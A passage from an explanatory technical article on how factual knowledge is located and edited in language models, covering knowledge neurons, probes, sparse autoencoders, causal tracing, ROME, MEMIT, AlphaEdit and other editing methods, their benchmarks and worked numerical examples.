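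A more independent test used text from the web. On average, the neurons were much more active for passages that mentioned both the subject and the answer than for those that mentioned only the subject. Two neurons linked to Ireland's capital responded strongly to a sentence that called Dublin the country's capital and largest city. They responded much less to one that called Dublin an iconic destination in Ireland, which names both places but doesn't say that Dublin is the capital.

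Most of the neurons were in BERT's top layers, whereas Meng and colleagues found the largest effects in the middle layers of GPT-2 XL. The two results don't necessarily conflict, because Dai and colleagues looked at the blank, where BERT produces its answer, while the middle-layer effects were at the subject.

### Objections to knowledge neurons

In *What does the Knowledge Neuron Thesis Have to do with Knowledge?*, Niu, Liu and colleagues (2024) applied the same method to grammar, using sentences in which a word such as "this" or "these" has to agree with the noun after it. In BERT, the method found one neuron for the singular words "this" and "that" and another for the plural "these" and "those", so grammatical number was at least as easy to localize as a fact.

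This result alone doesn't rule out knowledge neurons. A model could use the same kind of component for facts and grammar, and Niu and colleagues found the grammar neurons by looking for them. But it suggests that the method finds neurons that promote certain words, whatever the reason for those words.

Niu and colleagues also found that changing the neurons often shifted probabilities without changing the model's answer. This is compatible with the earlier results, because a 29 percent reduction would lower a probability of 0.6 to about 0.43, which might still be higher than any other word's. Correcting or removing a fact, however, requires changing the answer.

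They conclude that MLP layers store patterns of word use rather than knowledge, because they report that facts edited with ROME often fail to carry over to synonyms. A model that has learned that dentists treat toothaches should also say that they treat tooth pain. Whether this failure rules out "knowledge" depends on how much consistency the word requires. Wang and colleagues use a weaker definition that only requires a model to give a correct answer, and a pattern of word use could be enough to meet it.

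Another objection is to the assumption that each fact has its own set of neurons. *Knowledge Localization* (2024) divides facts by whether different wordings lead to consistent neurons, and reports that facts with inconsistent neurons are widespread. Dai and colleagues' filter would hide much of this variation because it discards neurons that appear for only a few wordings.

The proposed alternative, query localization, is that neurons correspond to particular queries instead of facts, and that the model selects them dynamically when it answers. A method built on this assumption was 8 and 9 percent better than two other methods at erasing facts from Llama 3 8B. This is some evidence for the idea, although a method can improve results even if the explanation behind it is not entirely correct.

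Redundancy also complicates any test that switches neurons off. Suppose a model has two routes to "Dublin", each enough to produce the answer. Switching off one route changes nothing, so that route looks unimportant. Restoring either route might bring the answer back, so both look important. The results differ because suppression tests whether a component is necessary, while restoration tests whether it is enough under the conditions of the experiment. Such redundancy is a realistic possibility, since Hochman and colleagues found second paths in LLaMA and Qwen.

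### Probes

A probe is a small classifier that researchers train to predict something from a model's internal states. For example, they could train a probe to predict a country's continent, using the vectors that a model produces for 150 countries. If the probe also works for countries outside its training data, the vectors contain information about continents. Training the probe on only a few neurons, which researchers call sparse probing, can show whether a small part of the model contains this information.

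Probes take little compute and don't require intervening in the model, but their results are easy to overinterpret. Niu and colleagues point out that a probe's success may reflect its own training instead of the model. A powerful enough classifier could infer continents from very indirect clues. One check is to train the probe on random labels. If it learns these just as well, its success on the real labels is little evidence about the model.

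Even a reliable probe does not show whether the model uses the information. For instance, a probe might recover the number of letters in "Ireland" from the word's vector, even if the model does not use that number to produce "Dublin". Meng and colleagues cite this limitation as a reason to prefer causal methods.

### Sparse autoencoders

Researchers have to know what they are looking for before they can train a probe. With sparse autoencoders, they look for directions instead of single neurons and can find candidate features that nobody had thought to test.

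A sparse autoencoder is a small network that rewrites a vector x as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary:

x ≈ z1 d1 + z2 d2 + … + zm dm

Each d is a direction, and each z is the strength of the corresponding feature. Most of the strengths are zero on any given input. The network's encoder calculates the strengths, and its decoder contains the directions and uses them to rebuild the vector. In an idealized case, the vector for "Dublin" might be three times a "capital city" direction plus twice an "Ireland" direction.

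In the standard version, training minimizes:

Loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ (|z1| + |z2| + … + |zm|)

Here x̂ is the rebuilt vector. The first term penalizes inaccurate rebuilding, and the second penalizes using many features at high strength. A larger λ produces sparser but less accurate descriptions. Other versions set the number of active features directly.

Researchers then name a feature based on the texts that activate it. Early work on small transformers found features for DNA sequences and legal language. Later projects applied the method to much larger models, including Claude 3 Sonnet and GPT-4. Researchers have also used such features to steer a model's output.

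Nobody knows a real model's true features, so the dictionary can't be checked against them. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, therefore created artificial data with known features. They generated 100-entry vectors from a set of 3,200 directions, with about 20 active at a time. They then trained four types of autoencoder, giving each the correct number of features and level of sparsity.

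When some features were much more common than others, as researchers find in practice, all four types captured about 71 percent of the variation in the data. But three of them recovered just 7 to 9 percent of the true features, almost all of them common ones. The fourth type, TopK, which allows a fixed number of active features for each input, recovered 43 percent. When every feature was equally common, TopK recovered 99.9 percent, while another leading type, BatchTopK, found only three of the 3,200. An autoencoder can therefore rebuild vectors fairly well using mostly the wrong features. The autoencoders missed rare features most often, which is a concern for researchers looking for obscure facts.

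The researchers also tested autoencoders on real models, using dictionaries of 73,728 features for Gemma 2 2B. They compared fully trained autoencoders with versions in which they set part of the autoencoder at random and restricted how it could learn. One version had fixed random directions, another had a fixed random encoder, and a third had directions that could change but had to stay close to their random starting points. If the standard tests measure whether an autoencoder has found meaningful features, the fully trained autoencoders should score much better.

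| Test | What it measures | Fully trained | Constrained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reconstruction | How accurately the features rebuild the vector | 0.85 | 0.79 |
| Interpretability | How well an automated method can describe what activates a feature | 0.90 | 0.87 |
| Sparse probing | How well individual features match known concepts | 0.72 | 0.69 |
| Causal editing | Whether changing features produces precise changes in the model | 0.72 | 0.73 |

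The gaps were small, and the constrained versions did slightly better on causal editing. Korznikov and colleagues conclude that passing the current tests doesn't show that an autoencoder has found meaningful features.

A defender of sparse autoencoders could reply that the constrained versions aren't really random, because part of each network still learns from the model's internal states. When the directions only have to stay close to their starting points, each can turn by up to 37 degrees. In a space with thousands of dimensions, this is enough to give a random direction a similarity of 0.6 with almost any target, where 1 is a perfect match. These autoencoders could therefore have learned something meaningful despite the constraint.

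This reply has some merit, but it doesn't show that the tests work. They are supposed to distinguish good dictionaries from bad ones, yet an autoencoder with entirely fixed random directions also remained competitive. The results for TopK suggest that some designs are better than others, though an advantage on artificial data may not carry over to language models. For now, a feature that activates on texts about Dublin is a reasonable hypothesis about how a model represents the city. Researchers need to test it by changing the feature and comparing the result with a suitable random baseline.

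### Three meanings of localization

Some of the disagreement about where knowledge is comes from using one word for different claims. A survey that appeared as a preprint in August 2026, and so without peer review, distinguishes three kinds of localization. The fact that Ireland is in Europe can illustrate them:

| Kind of localization | Claim | Experiment that would support it |
|---|---|---|
| Representational | Researchers can read the knowledge from a small part of the model's internal state | Train a probe to predict continents from ten neurons, then test it on countries it has not seen |
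| Causal | Changing a small part of the internal state changes whether the model expresses the knowledge | Corrupt "Ireland" in a prompt about its continent, then restore one layer and see whether "Europe" returns |
| Editable | Changing a small part of the weights can change the knowledge without affecting much else | Edit one MLP layer so that the model places Ireland in Asia in many wordings, while other countries stay where they were |

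None of these experiments would establish either of the other claims. The probe doesn't change the model, so it can't show that the model uses those ten neurons or that editing them would work. Restoring a layer shows that its state affects the answer, but the relevant information could be spread over thousands of neurons, and because the experiment doesn't change any weights, it can't show that an edit would work. A successful edit might override the original fact while leaving it stored elsewhere. To show that the edited layer is special, researchers would also have to make equally small changes to other layers and get worse results.

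The answer also depends on whether researchers count neurons or features, because superposition can spread a feature over many neurons. Researchers who claim that a fact is localized therefore need to specify which units they counted and how many they allowed.

This distinction helps reconcile some of the results above. A neuron could respond reliably to sentences about Ireland's capital, which is representational evidence, but have too little causal influence to change the model's answer. The survey does not claim that the three kinds of localization are unrelated. They may often coincide, but researchers have rarely checked whether they do.

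The survey covers 96 papers and finds the evidence very uneven. The best-tested relationship is between causal and editable localization, which Hase and colleagues compared directly, fact by fact and layer by layer. Many studies provide some evidence of both representational and causal localization, but few compare the locations they find. Sharma and Le made this comparison and found that a model represented demographic information strongly in its early layers, while the measurable effects on its behaviour came mostly from later ones.

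Researchers know least about how representational and editable localization relate. The survey lists only three papers with evidence on both, and none that rigorously measures all three kinds of localization together. If a probe can read Ireland's continent from ten neurons, there is little evidence on whether editing those neurons would be a good way to change that fact in the model.

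## How a fact is rewritten in the weights

Causal tracing had suggested that MLP layers in the middle of a model store facts about a subject. Meng and colleagues designed ROME to test this. If it is true, rewriting one of those layers should be enough to give the subject a new fact. They present ROME as a tool for studying how models store knowledge, not as a practical way to update them, but many later methods build on it. Researchers call the general approach locate-then-edit because it first picks the layers thought to hold a fact and then changes their weights.

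### ROME

ROME changes only W, the second of an MLP layer's two weight matrices. W turns the list of numbers from the layer's first step into the layer's output. Geva and colleagues treat each number in that list as the weight given to a separate memory, while Meng and colleagues treat the whole list as a single key, k, and the output Wk as the value stored under it. For the three-memory layer that produced "Dublin", k would be (3, 1, 0) and Wk would be (7, 3, 1).

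Moving the Eiffel Tower to Rome takes three steps:

1. Find the key. The researchers run the model on short random texts that end in "Eiffel Tower", and average the lists that the chosen layer produces at the last token of the name. The random texts make the key depend less on context. Without them, ROME's overall score in GPT-2 XL fell from 89.2 to 86.1.
2. Find the value. They search for a vector v that makes the model answer "Rome" when they substitute it for the layer's output at that token. The search also penalizes vectors that change how the model completes "Eiffel Tower is a", since the tower should still be a tower.
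3. Change W so that Wk = v.

The weights stay the same until the third step. Much of the difficulty is in the second, because v has to carry the new fact without losing the model's existing information about the subject. This does not always succeed. When Meng and colleagues edited GPT-2 XL to name Microsoft as the developer of the video game Sonic Drift 2, the model then described the game as a standard for Microsoft Office.

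Infinitely many changes to W would satisfy the third step. ROME picks the one that does the least damage to the layer's other memories, by solving this problem:

Minimize ‖ŴK − V‖² subject to Ŵk = v

Ŵ is the edited matrix. The columns of K are the layer's existing keys, and those of V are their values. Meng and colleagues assume that training has already made W the best fit for these pairs, which means that WKKᵀ = VKᵀ. Adding the new fact as a constraint, with a vector Λ as its Lagrange multiplier, gives ŴKKᵀ = VKᵀ + Λkᵀ. They subtract the first equation from the second and write C for KKᵀ:

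(Ŵ − W)C = Λkᵀ, so Ŵ = W + Λ(C⁻¹k)ᵀ

The last step is to choose Λ so that Ŵk equals v. The result is ROME's update:

Ŵ = W + [(v − Wk) / ((C⁻¹k)ᵀk)] (C⁻¹k)ᵀ

The vector v − Wk is the difference between the desired output and the current one. C is the uncentred covariance of the keys, which measures how heavily the layer uses each direction. The researchers estimate C from 100,000 keys that GPT-2 XL produces on Wikipedia text, because nobody has a list of all the keys in a model. Only the relative sizes of C's entries matter, because multiplying C by a constant leaves the update unchanged.

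Training doesn't optimize for the least-squares fit that the derivation assumes, but the same formula gives the change that alters the outputs for existing keys as little as possible, even if W wasn't a perfect fit.

### A worked example

Suppose W is the 2×2 identity matrix, so the layer outputs its key unchanged. The subject's key is k = (1, 1), and the researchers want the value v = (1, 2). Let C be the diagonal matrix with entries 4 and 1, as it would be if the layer had received the key (1, 0) four times and (0, 1) once.

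- The current output is Wk = (1, 1), so the gap is v − Wk = (0, 1).
- Applying C⁻¹ divides the first entry of k by 4 and the second by 1, which gives C⁻¹k = (0.25, 1).
- The denominator is 0.25 × 1 + 1 × 1 = 1.25, and dividing the gap by it gives (0, 0.8).
- Multiplying this column by the row (0.25, 1) gives the change to W, which is [[0, 0], [0.2, 0.8]], written row by row.

The edited matrix is [[1, 0], [0.2, 1.8]]. It turns (1, 1) into (1, 2), so the edit succeeds. But it also moves the output for the common key (1, 0) by 0.2, to (1, 0.2), and the output for the rare key (0, 1) by 0.8, to (0, 1.8).

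ROME therefore disturbs common directions less than rare ones. This minimizes the total damage, counting each key as often as it occurs, which here is 4 × 0.2² + 0.8² = 0.8. Gradient descent on the new pair alone would produce the change [[0, 0], [0.5, 0.5]] and a total of 1.25. This difference may be one reason why ROME disturbed neighbouring facts less than plain fine-tuning did when Meng and colleagues tested both. It can only be part of the explanation, because real fine-tuning optimizes the probability of a word rather than fitting a fixed vector v, and they fine-tuned a different layer from the one ROME edits. Because ROME protects rare directions less, an edit could damage knowledge that depends on them while barely affecting a test on common facts.

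The formula also predicts how the edit will damage other outputs. Every affected output moves along the same line, v − Wk, by an amount that depends on how much its key overlaps with C⁻¹k. If the Louvre's key resembles the Eiffel Tower's, the edit will push the output for the Louvre towards Rome too.

### MEMIT

ROME inserts one fact at a time. Meng, Sen Sharma and colleagues (2022), in *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer*, introduced MEMIT to insert thousands together. For each layer it edits, MEMIT calculates:

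Δ = RK₁ᵀ(C₀ + K₁K₁ᵀ)⁻¹

Δ is the change to W. Each column of K₁ is the key of a new fact, and each column of R is the gap between the desired output and the current one. C₀ serves the same purpose as C, but its scale now matters. It is the average of kkᵀ over ordinary text, multiplied by a number λ that the researchers choose. A larger λ gives more weight to old knowledge, and a typical value is 15,000.

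MEMIT minimizes the combined error on old and new facts, so it may make only a partial edit, whereas ROME requires each new fact to fit exactly. In the example, with C₀ equal to the same diagonal matrix, the change is about [[0, 0], [0.11, 0.44]]. It is still split 1:4 between the common and rare directions, but the second entry of the output reaches only 1.56 instead of 2.

MEMIT compensates by spreading the edit over several layers. In GPT-J it changes layers 3 to 8, which causal tracing had picked out. The researchers first find a vector z that would make the model give the new answer if it replaced the subject's residual stream at layer 8. They then work upwards from layer 3. At layer l, they try to add this much:

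(z − h) / (L − l + 1)

Here h is the current residual stream at the last edited layer, L. With six layers, the edit to the first is meant to close a sixth of the gap, the edit to the second a fifth of what remains, and so on until the last, which is meant to close the rest. *Generalizable Model Editing Could Be More Than Direct Generalization* (2026) explains that each layer would contribute an equal share if every edit achieved its intended effect. The researchers run the model again after changing each layer, so later edits can make up some of what earlier ones missed.

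For small numbers of edits, ROME did better on reworded prompts, and Meng and colleagues think ROME's exact constraint is the likely reason. MEMIT did better with larger numbers. ROME's performance was already declining at 32 edits, whereas MEMIT still worked at 10,000. MEMIT took about 7.4 hours to make those 10,000 edits and ROME took 12.3, though the team had not tried to make MEMIT fast.

### AlphaEdit

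MEMIT trades old knowledge against new. Fang, Jiang and colleagues (2024), in *AlphaEdit*, tried to avoid the trade by allowing only changes that have no effect on the keys they want to preserve. They collect these keys, K₀, from 100,000 facts in Wikipedia. They then look for directions that the keys don't use and build a matrix P that keeps only the part of a change acting on those directions. Mathematically, this is a projection onto the null space of K₀, and it ensures that ΔPK₀ = 0. The update is:

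Δ = RK₁ᵀP(KₚKₚᵀP + K₁K₁ᵀP + I)⁻¹

Kₚ contains the keys of facts edited earlier, so the term with Kₚ helps keep new edits from undoing old ones. The identity matrix I comes from a penalty on large changes. The researchers only need to compute P once for each layer they edit, and can add it to MEMIT's code in one line.

Suppose that (1, 0) is the only key to preserve in the example. P is then [[0, 0], [0, 1]], which removes any part of a change that would act on (1, 0). The only permitted change that makes the edit succeed exactly is [[0, 0], [0, 1]]. It leaves the output for the common key (1, 0) the same and moves the output for the rare key (0, 1) by 1 instead of 0.8. AlphaEdit's own formula gives half of this change, [[0, 0], [0, 0.5]], because it penalizes large changes.

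| Method | Second row of the change | Second entry of the output for (1, 1); target 2 | Shift for common key (1, 0) | Shift for rare key (0, 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient descent on the new pair alone | (0.5, 0.5) | 2 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| ROME | (0.2, 0.8) | 2 | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| MEMIT, one layer | (0.11, 0.44) | 1.56 | 0.11 | 0.44 |
| Exact edit that protects (1, 0) | (0, 1) | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| AlphaEdit's formula, protecting (1, 0) | (0, 0.5) | 1.5 | 0 | 0.5 |

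If the researchers also wanted to preserve (0, 1), P would be zero and they could not make the edit. AlphaEdit depends on the layer having spare directions. Keys in real models have thousands of entries, so some directions are barely used, but few are completely unused. Fang and colleagues therefore treat a direction as free if its eigenvalue, a measure of how much the preserved keys use it, is at most 0.01.

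The proof that an edit with AlphaEdit leaves preserved knowledge unchanged is correct for a true null space. In practice, the protection is approximate and covers only the facts in the sample. A fact outside the sample could depend on one of the supposedly free directions, where AlphaEdit concentrates its changes.

### Learned editors

Researchers can also train a second network to make edits instead of deriving a formula. *Fast Model Editing at Scale* (2021) introduced the best-known example, MEND. It starts from the fine-tuning gradient, the change to the weights that would most quickly make the new answer more likely. For a single token, this gradient is the product of a column vector and a row vector, like ROME's update, so MEND's networks only have to process two vectors instead of a matrix with millions of entries. They learn from example edits to turn the raw gradient into a change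 that carries over to rewordings and leaves other facts unchanged.

The edited model has the same size and speed as the original. MEND's networks take hours or days to train before they can make any edits. After that, an edit to GPT-2 XL takes about a tenth of a second, compared with about two seconds for ROME.

MEND's networks learn to edit one particular set of weights. *A Survey on Knowledge Editing of Neural Networks* (2023) points out that every edit moves the model further from those weights, until MEND can no longer edit it. A later learned editor, MALMEN, can insert thousands of facts at once.

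### Added memories

Other methods leave the original weights unchanged and store edits separately. GRACE, from *Aging with GRACE* (2022), adds a codebook to one layer. Each entry has a key, a replacement value and a radius. When the vector entering the layer falls within the radius of a key, the model uses the stored value in place of the layer's normal output. Otherwise, the layer runs as before.

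To add an edit, GRACE compares the new input with the existing keys. If none is close, it creates an entry and trains a value that produces the desired answer. If a nearby entry already gives that answer, GRACE widens its radius, and if the entry gives a different answer, GRACE splits the space between the two. The codebook grows as edits accumulate, and the model has to search it every time it runs.

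A reworded question triggers the edit only if its vector falls within the radius. Fang and colleagues report that after 2,000 ZsRE edits to LLaMA3, GRACE answered 93.6 percent of the original prompts correctly but only 1.0 percent of the reworded ones. The second figure is suspiciously low, because when a reworded question falls outside the radius, the model should answer as it did before the edits, and the unedited model got 36.3 percent right. Something in the set-up may have put GRACE at a disadvantage.

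*WISE* (2024) argues that existing methods for long series of edits can hardly achieve reliability, generality and locality at the same time. Its method keeps pretrained knowledge in a main memory and edits in a side memory, and a router chooses between them for each query. WISE stores groups of edits in different parts of the side memory and then merges them. The method requires extra weights and a routing step each time the model runs.

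### Facts supplied in the prompt

The simplest method is to put the new fact, such as "The Eiffel Tower is in Rome", in the prompt before the user's question, as IKE does. This needs no access to the weights, but it makes every prompt longer, and a system with thousands of edits has to select the relevant ones. *Towards Scalable Lifelong Knowledge Editing with Selective Knowledge Suppression* (2026) proposes LightEdit, which trains a selector to do this. Retrieval is a serious alternative to changing the weights. *Revisiting Parameter-Based Knowledge Editing in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that retrieval remains robust over a series of edits.

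| Method | What it stores | Where | Cost when the model runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| ROME, MEMIT, AlphaEdit | New values for the subjects' keys | Existing MLP weights | None |
| MEND | Weight changes calculated by a trained network | Existing weights | None |
| GRACE | Keys, replacement values and radii | A codebook at one layer | A search through the codebook |
| WISE | Edited weights | A side memory | Extra memory and a routing decision |
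| In-context editing | Statements in ordinary language | Outside the model | A longer prompt, and a search if there are many edits |

### CounterFact and ZsRE

Most of the published scores come from two datasets. One, ZsRE, is a question-answering dataset that other researchers adapted for editing. In the version Meng and colleagues used, each of the 10,000 records has a fact, a rewording of it and an unrelated fact. The facts are true, so the test resembles ordinary updating. An edit passes only if the new answer is the model's top choice.

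ZsRE's test for side effects is weak. It picks the unrelated fact at random, so after an edit about the Eiffel Tower, it might only check a question about a footballer. Meng and colleagues tested seven editing methods on GPT-2 XL, and all scored between 23 and 25 percent on the unrelated facts. The unedited model scored only 24.2 percent, because the test counts correct answers and GPT-2 XL gets most of these questions wrong even without editing.

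CounterFact is designed to be a harder test of editing. Each of its 21,919 records contains a false fact to which the model initially assigns a low probability. It tests for side effects with questions about other subjects that share the original answer. For an edit that moves the Eiffel Tower out of Paris, these include places such as the Louvre and the Champs-Élysées, whose keys are likely to be similar. Other prompts have the model write freely about the edited subject, so that researchers can measure how repetitive the text is and how consistent it is with the new fact.

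CounterFact is also more lenient in that an edit passes if the model gives the new answer a higher probability than the old one, even if it prefers some third answer to both. An edit from "Paris" to "Rome" passes if "Rome" has a probability of 2 percent and "Paris" 1 percent. A model that can no longer distinguish the two answers would score about 50 percent, so a score of 50 can mean complete failure.

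### The scores that researchers claimed

The table gives the CounterFact results that the methods' developers reported in 2022 and 2024. Specificity is the share of questions about neighbouring subjects for which the model still ranks the true answer above the false one. The unedited model's score is in brackets.

| Method and model | Edits | Reported by | New answer preferred (%) | Same, reworded (%) | Specificity (%) |
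|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ROME, GPT-J | One at a time, 2,000 separate tests | Meng and colleagues, on ROME | 99.9 | 99.1 | 78.9 (83.0) |
| ROME, GPT-J | 10,000 in succession | Meng and colleagues, on MEMIT | 50.2 | 50.4 | 50.2 (83.5) |
| MEMIT, GPT-J | 10,000 at once | Meng and colleagues, on MEMIT | 98.9 | 88.6 | 73.7 (83.5) |
| MEMIT, GPT-J | 2,000 in batches of 100 | Fang and colleagues | 98.6 | 95.5 | 63.6 (83.1) |
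| AlphaEdit, GPT-J | 2,000 in batches of 100 | Fang and colleagues | 99.8 | 96.4 | 75.5 (83.1) |
| MEMIT, LLaMA3 8B | 2,000 in batches of 100 | Fang and colleagues | 65.7 | 64.7 | 51.6 (89.5) |
| AlphaEdit, LLaMA3 8B | 2,000 in batches of 100 | Fang and colleagues | 98.9 | 94.2 | 67.9 (89.5) |

In both the ROME papers and the later ones, a single edit is easy to insert. Inserting many without changing neighbouring facts is harder, and even AlphaEdit loses more than 20 points of specificity on LLaMA3. Specificity also seems to depend on whether the edits are made in batches or all at once. MEMIT's specificity in GPT-J was lower after 2,000 edits in batches than after 10,000 at once, although different teams ran the two tests.

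Meng and colleagues report that after 10,000 edits with MEMIT, GPT-J gave the new answer to 96.7 percent of the original ZsRE prompts and 89.7 percent of the reworded ones. Fang and colleagues report 99.8 and 96.0 percent for AlphaEdit after 2,000 edits to the same model.

AlphaEdit's main claim is an average improvement of 36.7 percent, but the size of the gain depends on which method it is compared with. Against what Fang and colleagues call the best baseline, the average gain is 12.5 percent on the original prompts and 16.8 percent on reworded ones. For LLaMA3 they report a gain of 32.85 on the original prompts, which matches AlphaEdit's lead over a method called RECT on the CounterFact dataset. Plain fine-tuning scored higher than RECT on that measure, 83.3 percent to 66.1, though it damaged the model's other abilities far more.

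Automatic scores can also miss damage that people notice. Meng and colleagues asked 15 volunteers to compare text from models edited with ROME and with a restrained form of fine-tuning. The volunteers were 1.8 times as likely to judge ROME's text more consistent with the new fact, but they tended to find it less fluent, even though the automatic measure of fluency had shown almost no difference.

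### The leading methods in 2026

No common test has established a single best method. *The Model Agreed, But Didn't Learn* (2026) chose AlphaEdit, RLEdit and UltraEdit to represent mainstream weight editing. RLEdit uses reinforcement learning to train an editor network, while UltraEdit calculates its changes without training one. *Rethinking Sequential Locate-Then-Edit* (2026) cites two newer methods: SUIT, which appeared at the ICLR conference in 2026, and MEMOIR.

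RoSE, a method from *Beyond the Covariance Trap* (2026), outperformed AlphaEdit, WISE and GRACE in its developers' test of how well edited models follow instructions. Its lead lasted up to 40 successive edits in Qwen2.5-7B but only 20 in Llama-3.1-8B. The AlphaEdit and MEMIT experiments involved thousands of edits, so these results are weak evidence of which method would work best for a large update.

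AlphaEdit remains a common baseline, but other teams sometimes get lower scores with it than its developers reported. *Generalizable Lifelong Model Editing via Preference Optimization* (2026) reports averages of 0.54 and 0.50 for it in two sets of results on ZsRE, on a scale from 0 to 1. Those averages combine several measures, some stricter than the original ones, so they don't directly contradict the earlier figures.

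## Whether knowing the location helps to edit

ROME and MEMIT edit layers that causal tracing identified, but their success doesn't show that those layers store the facts. Meng and colleagues compared averages over many facts, and tracing and editing results can agree on average even when they disagree for individual facts. If edits work because they target the layer that stores the fact, and tracing puts the Eiffel Tower's location at layer 18, an edit there should work better than one at layer 6.

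### Tracing and edit success, fact by fact

Hase and colleagues tested this on the 652 facts that they had traced in GPT-J. Using ROME, they gave each fact a false answer at nine of the model's 28 layers, editing one layer at a time. They measured success with a rewrite score:

Rewrite score = (P_after − P_before) / (1 − P_before)

P_before and P_after are the probabilities of the false answer before and after the edit. If an edit raised the probability of "Rome" from 0.02 to 0.51, the score would be 0.49 / 0.98 = 0.5.

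If tracing finds the best place to edit, facts with a strong tracing effect at a layer should be easier to rewrite there. At layer 6, ROME's default in GPT-J, the correlation between tracing effect and editing success was −0.13, so facts with stronger traces tended to be slightly harder to rewrite. At most other layers, the correlation was close to zero.

The researchers then asked how well they could predict the rewrite score from the layer, from the tracing effect, or from both. They measured this with R-squared:

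R² = 1 − (sum of squared prediction errors) / (sum of squared differences from the average score)

Suppose that two edits at one layer score 0.9 and 1.0, and two at another score 0.2 and 0.3. The overall average is 0.6, and the squared differences from it add up to 0.5. Someone who knows only the layer would predict 0.95 for the first pair and 0.25 for the second. Each prediction is off by 0.05, and the squared errors add up to 0.01. R² is 1 − 0.01/0.5 = 0.98, so the choice of layer accounts for 98 percent of the variance.

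In GPT-J, the choice of layer explained 94.7 percent of the variance in rewrite scores, and the tracing effect alone explained 1.6 percent. Together they explained 94.8 percent, so the tracing effect added almost nothing.

The 94.7 percent figure is weaker evidence than it seems, because ROME's average score was above 96 percent at every layer tested except the last. Much of the variance therefore probably comes from edits failing at the last layer, which leaves few differences for tracing to explain. The results for reworded prompts are more informative. The choice of layer explained only 27.9 percent of the variance there, which left much more for tracing to explain, but adding tracing raised the figure to only 30.3 percent.

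Another objection is that a fact might be spread so widely that any layer holds part of it. Hase and colleagues therefore looked separately at 74 facts with strong tracing effects in only a few layers. For these, tracing added 0.2 percentage points. They got similar results with GPT-2 XL, with the ZsRE dataset, and with a different localization method that sets internal states to zero.

### Four other kinds of edit

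Causal tracing involves recovering the true answer after the subject has been corrupted, whereas ordinary editing leaves the subject intact and inserts a false answer. To test whether this mismatch explained their result, Hase and colleagues designed four variants of the editing task and tried each with ROME, MEMIT and two forms of fine-tuning. One of their prompts is "Autonomous University of Madrid, which is located in", which GPT-J should complete with "Spain".

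| Task | What the edit should do | Most that tracing added to R² (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Error Injection (the ordinary task) | Make the model answer "Sweden" | 0.2 |
| Tracing Reversal | Make it give the answer it gave when noise hid the subject | 1.5 |
| Fact Erasure | Make "Spain" less likely | 0.3 |
| Fact Amplification | Make "Spain" more likely | 1.1 |
| Fact Forcing | Make it answer "Spain" even when noise hides the subject | 3.2 |

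Causal tracing helped most with Fact Forcing, the task that most closely resembles it. But Fact Forcing has little practical use, and even for this task, always editing an early-to-middle layer worked better than using tracing to choose the layer. The result for Fact Erasure matters more, since one might expect a fact's location to be most useful for removing it.

### Why editing works elsewhere

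Hase and colleagues suggest that an edit to one layer can override information from others. A fact builds up gradually in the residual stream, so the edit might add enough in favour of "Sweden" to outweigh what several other layers add in favour of "Spain". They think many layers could store a given fact, and some happen to do so.

This fits how ROME works, because its search for a new value doesn't require the layer to have held the original fact. But Hase and colleagues point out that reordering a transformer's layers badly damages the model, so it should matter where information enters the stream. They leave this difficulty unresolved.

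These experiments are strong evidence against using causal tracing to choose which layer to edit for a particular fact, at least in the two older models tested. They don't show that tracing is wrong about where a model processes a fact, or that knowing a model's mechanisms is useless for editing. Tracing highlighted the last token of the subject, and ROME works better on average there than at other tokens.

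The results also weaken the common argument that a successful edit confirms where a fact is stored. *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?* (2025) raises the same problem for attention heads, where changing the internal states of randomly chosen heads worked about as well as changing those that a localization method had picked.

### Results from diffusion models

Researchers have since compared tracing with editing in masked diffusion models, which fill in hidden words using the text on both sides. *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.98 between tracing effects and editing success across the layers of the model LLaDA. In another model, Dream, the correlation was only 0.33, because edits still worked well in layers where the tracing effect had declined. Two other localization methods agreed closely with causal tracing in both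 models, so a faulty tracing method probably doesn't explain the low correlation in Dream. Even the LLaDA result only shows which layers work best overall, not whether tracing could pick the right layer for a particular fact.

Knowing the mechanism might instead help researchers decide what to write into the model. In GPT-style models, the subject's vector can't contain information about the words after the subject. Guo, Mao and Guo (2026) found in *Factual Access States in Diffusion Language Models* that diffusion models mix the wording of the relation into the subject's vector in the first attention layer. The key for a fact therefore changes when someone rephrases the question or asks it in reverse.

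They designed an edit that covers many such keys. It fits one new value to several versions of a statement, some with words hidden or context added, and another value to the reversed statement. On one set of reverse questions, accuracy rose from 22.4 to 63.2 percent in LLaDA-8B and from 20.3 to 83.6 percent in Dream-7B. This is promising, although someone who knew nothing about the mechanism might also think of training on reworded and reversed statements.

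### Editing the fact-lookup layers

The best evidence that knowing the location can help comes from *Mechanistic Unlearning* (Guo, Syed and colleagues, 2024). Guo and colleagues agree that causal tracing is a poor guide to editing, but attribute this to the kind of localization it does. Tracing measures effects on the model's final answer, so it may pick out components that extract a fact and present it in a particular format. If an edit changes only those components, the fact remains in the subject's vector, and a different kind of question might retrieve it.

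They therefore restricted their edits to the MLP layers that enrich the subject's vector, which they call the fact-lookup mechanism. Most of their tests used 1,567 athletes who play basketball, baseball or football. They trained probes to predict each athlete's sport and looked for the layers where the probes' accuracy rose quickly. These were layers 2 to 7 in Gemma-7B and 2 to 8 in Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3-8B.

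Probes were impractical for CounterFact because its answers don't fall into a few categories. So the researchers first identified the components that directly affect the right answer's score, then the MLP layers that supply those components with information.

The team edited the models by fine-tuning only the chosen components. The fact-lookup, causal-tracing and random regions contained the same number of parameters. When the researchers changed the sports that the models associated with 16 or 64 athletes, nearly every edit worked on the original prompt. Only the fact-lookup edits carried over meaningfully to multiple-choice questions, where they outperformed the others by more than 40 percent.

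In a related test, they tried to make a model forget which sport each basketball player plays. The table shows how often the model still answered correctly, so lower is better.

| Parameters changed | Original prompt (%) | Multiple choice (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Fact-lookup MLP layers | 0.2 | 11.0 |
| Whole model | 0.0 | 19.6 |
| All MLP layers | 0.0 | 27.9 |
| Region from attribution patching, a faster approximation of causal tracing | 0.0 | 76.7 |
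| Random region | 95.2 | 82.2 |
| Region from causal tracing | 20.1 | 84.9 |

A developer who checked only the original prompt would think attribution patching had worked perfectly. The choice of region matters here, but the whole-model result is nearly as good as the fact-lookup result. Much of the benefit may therefore come from avoiding a bad location.

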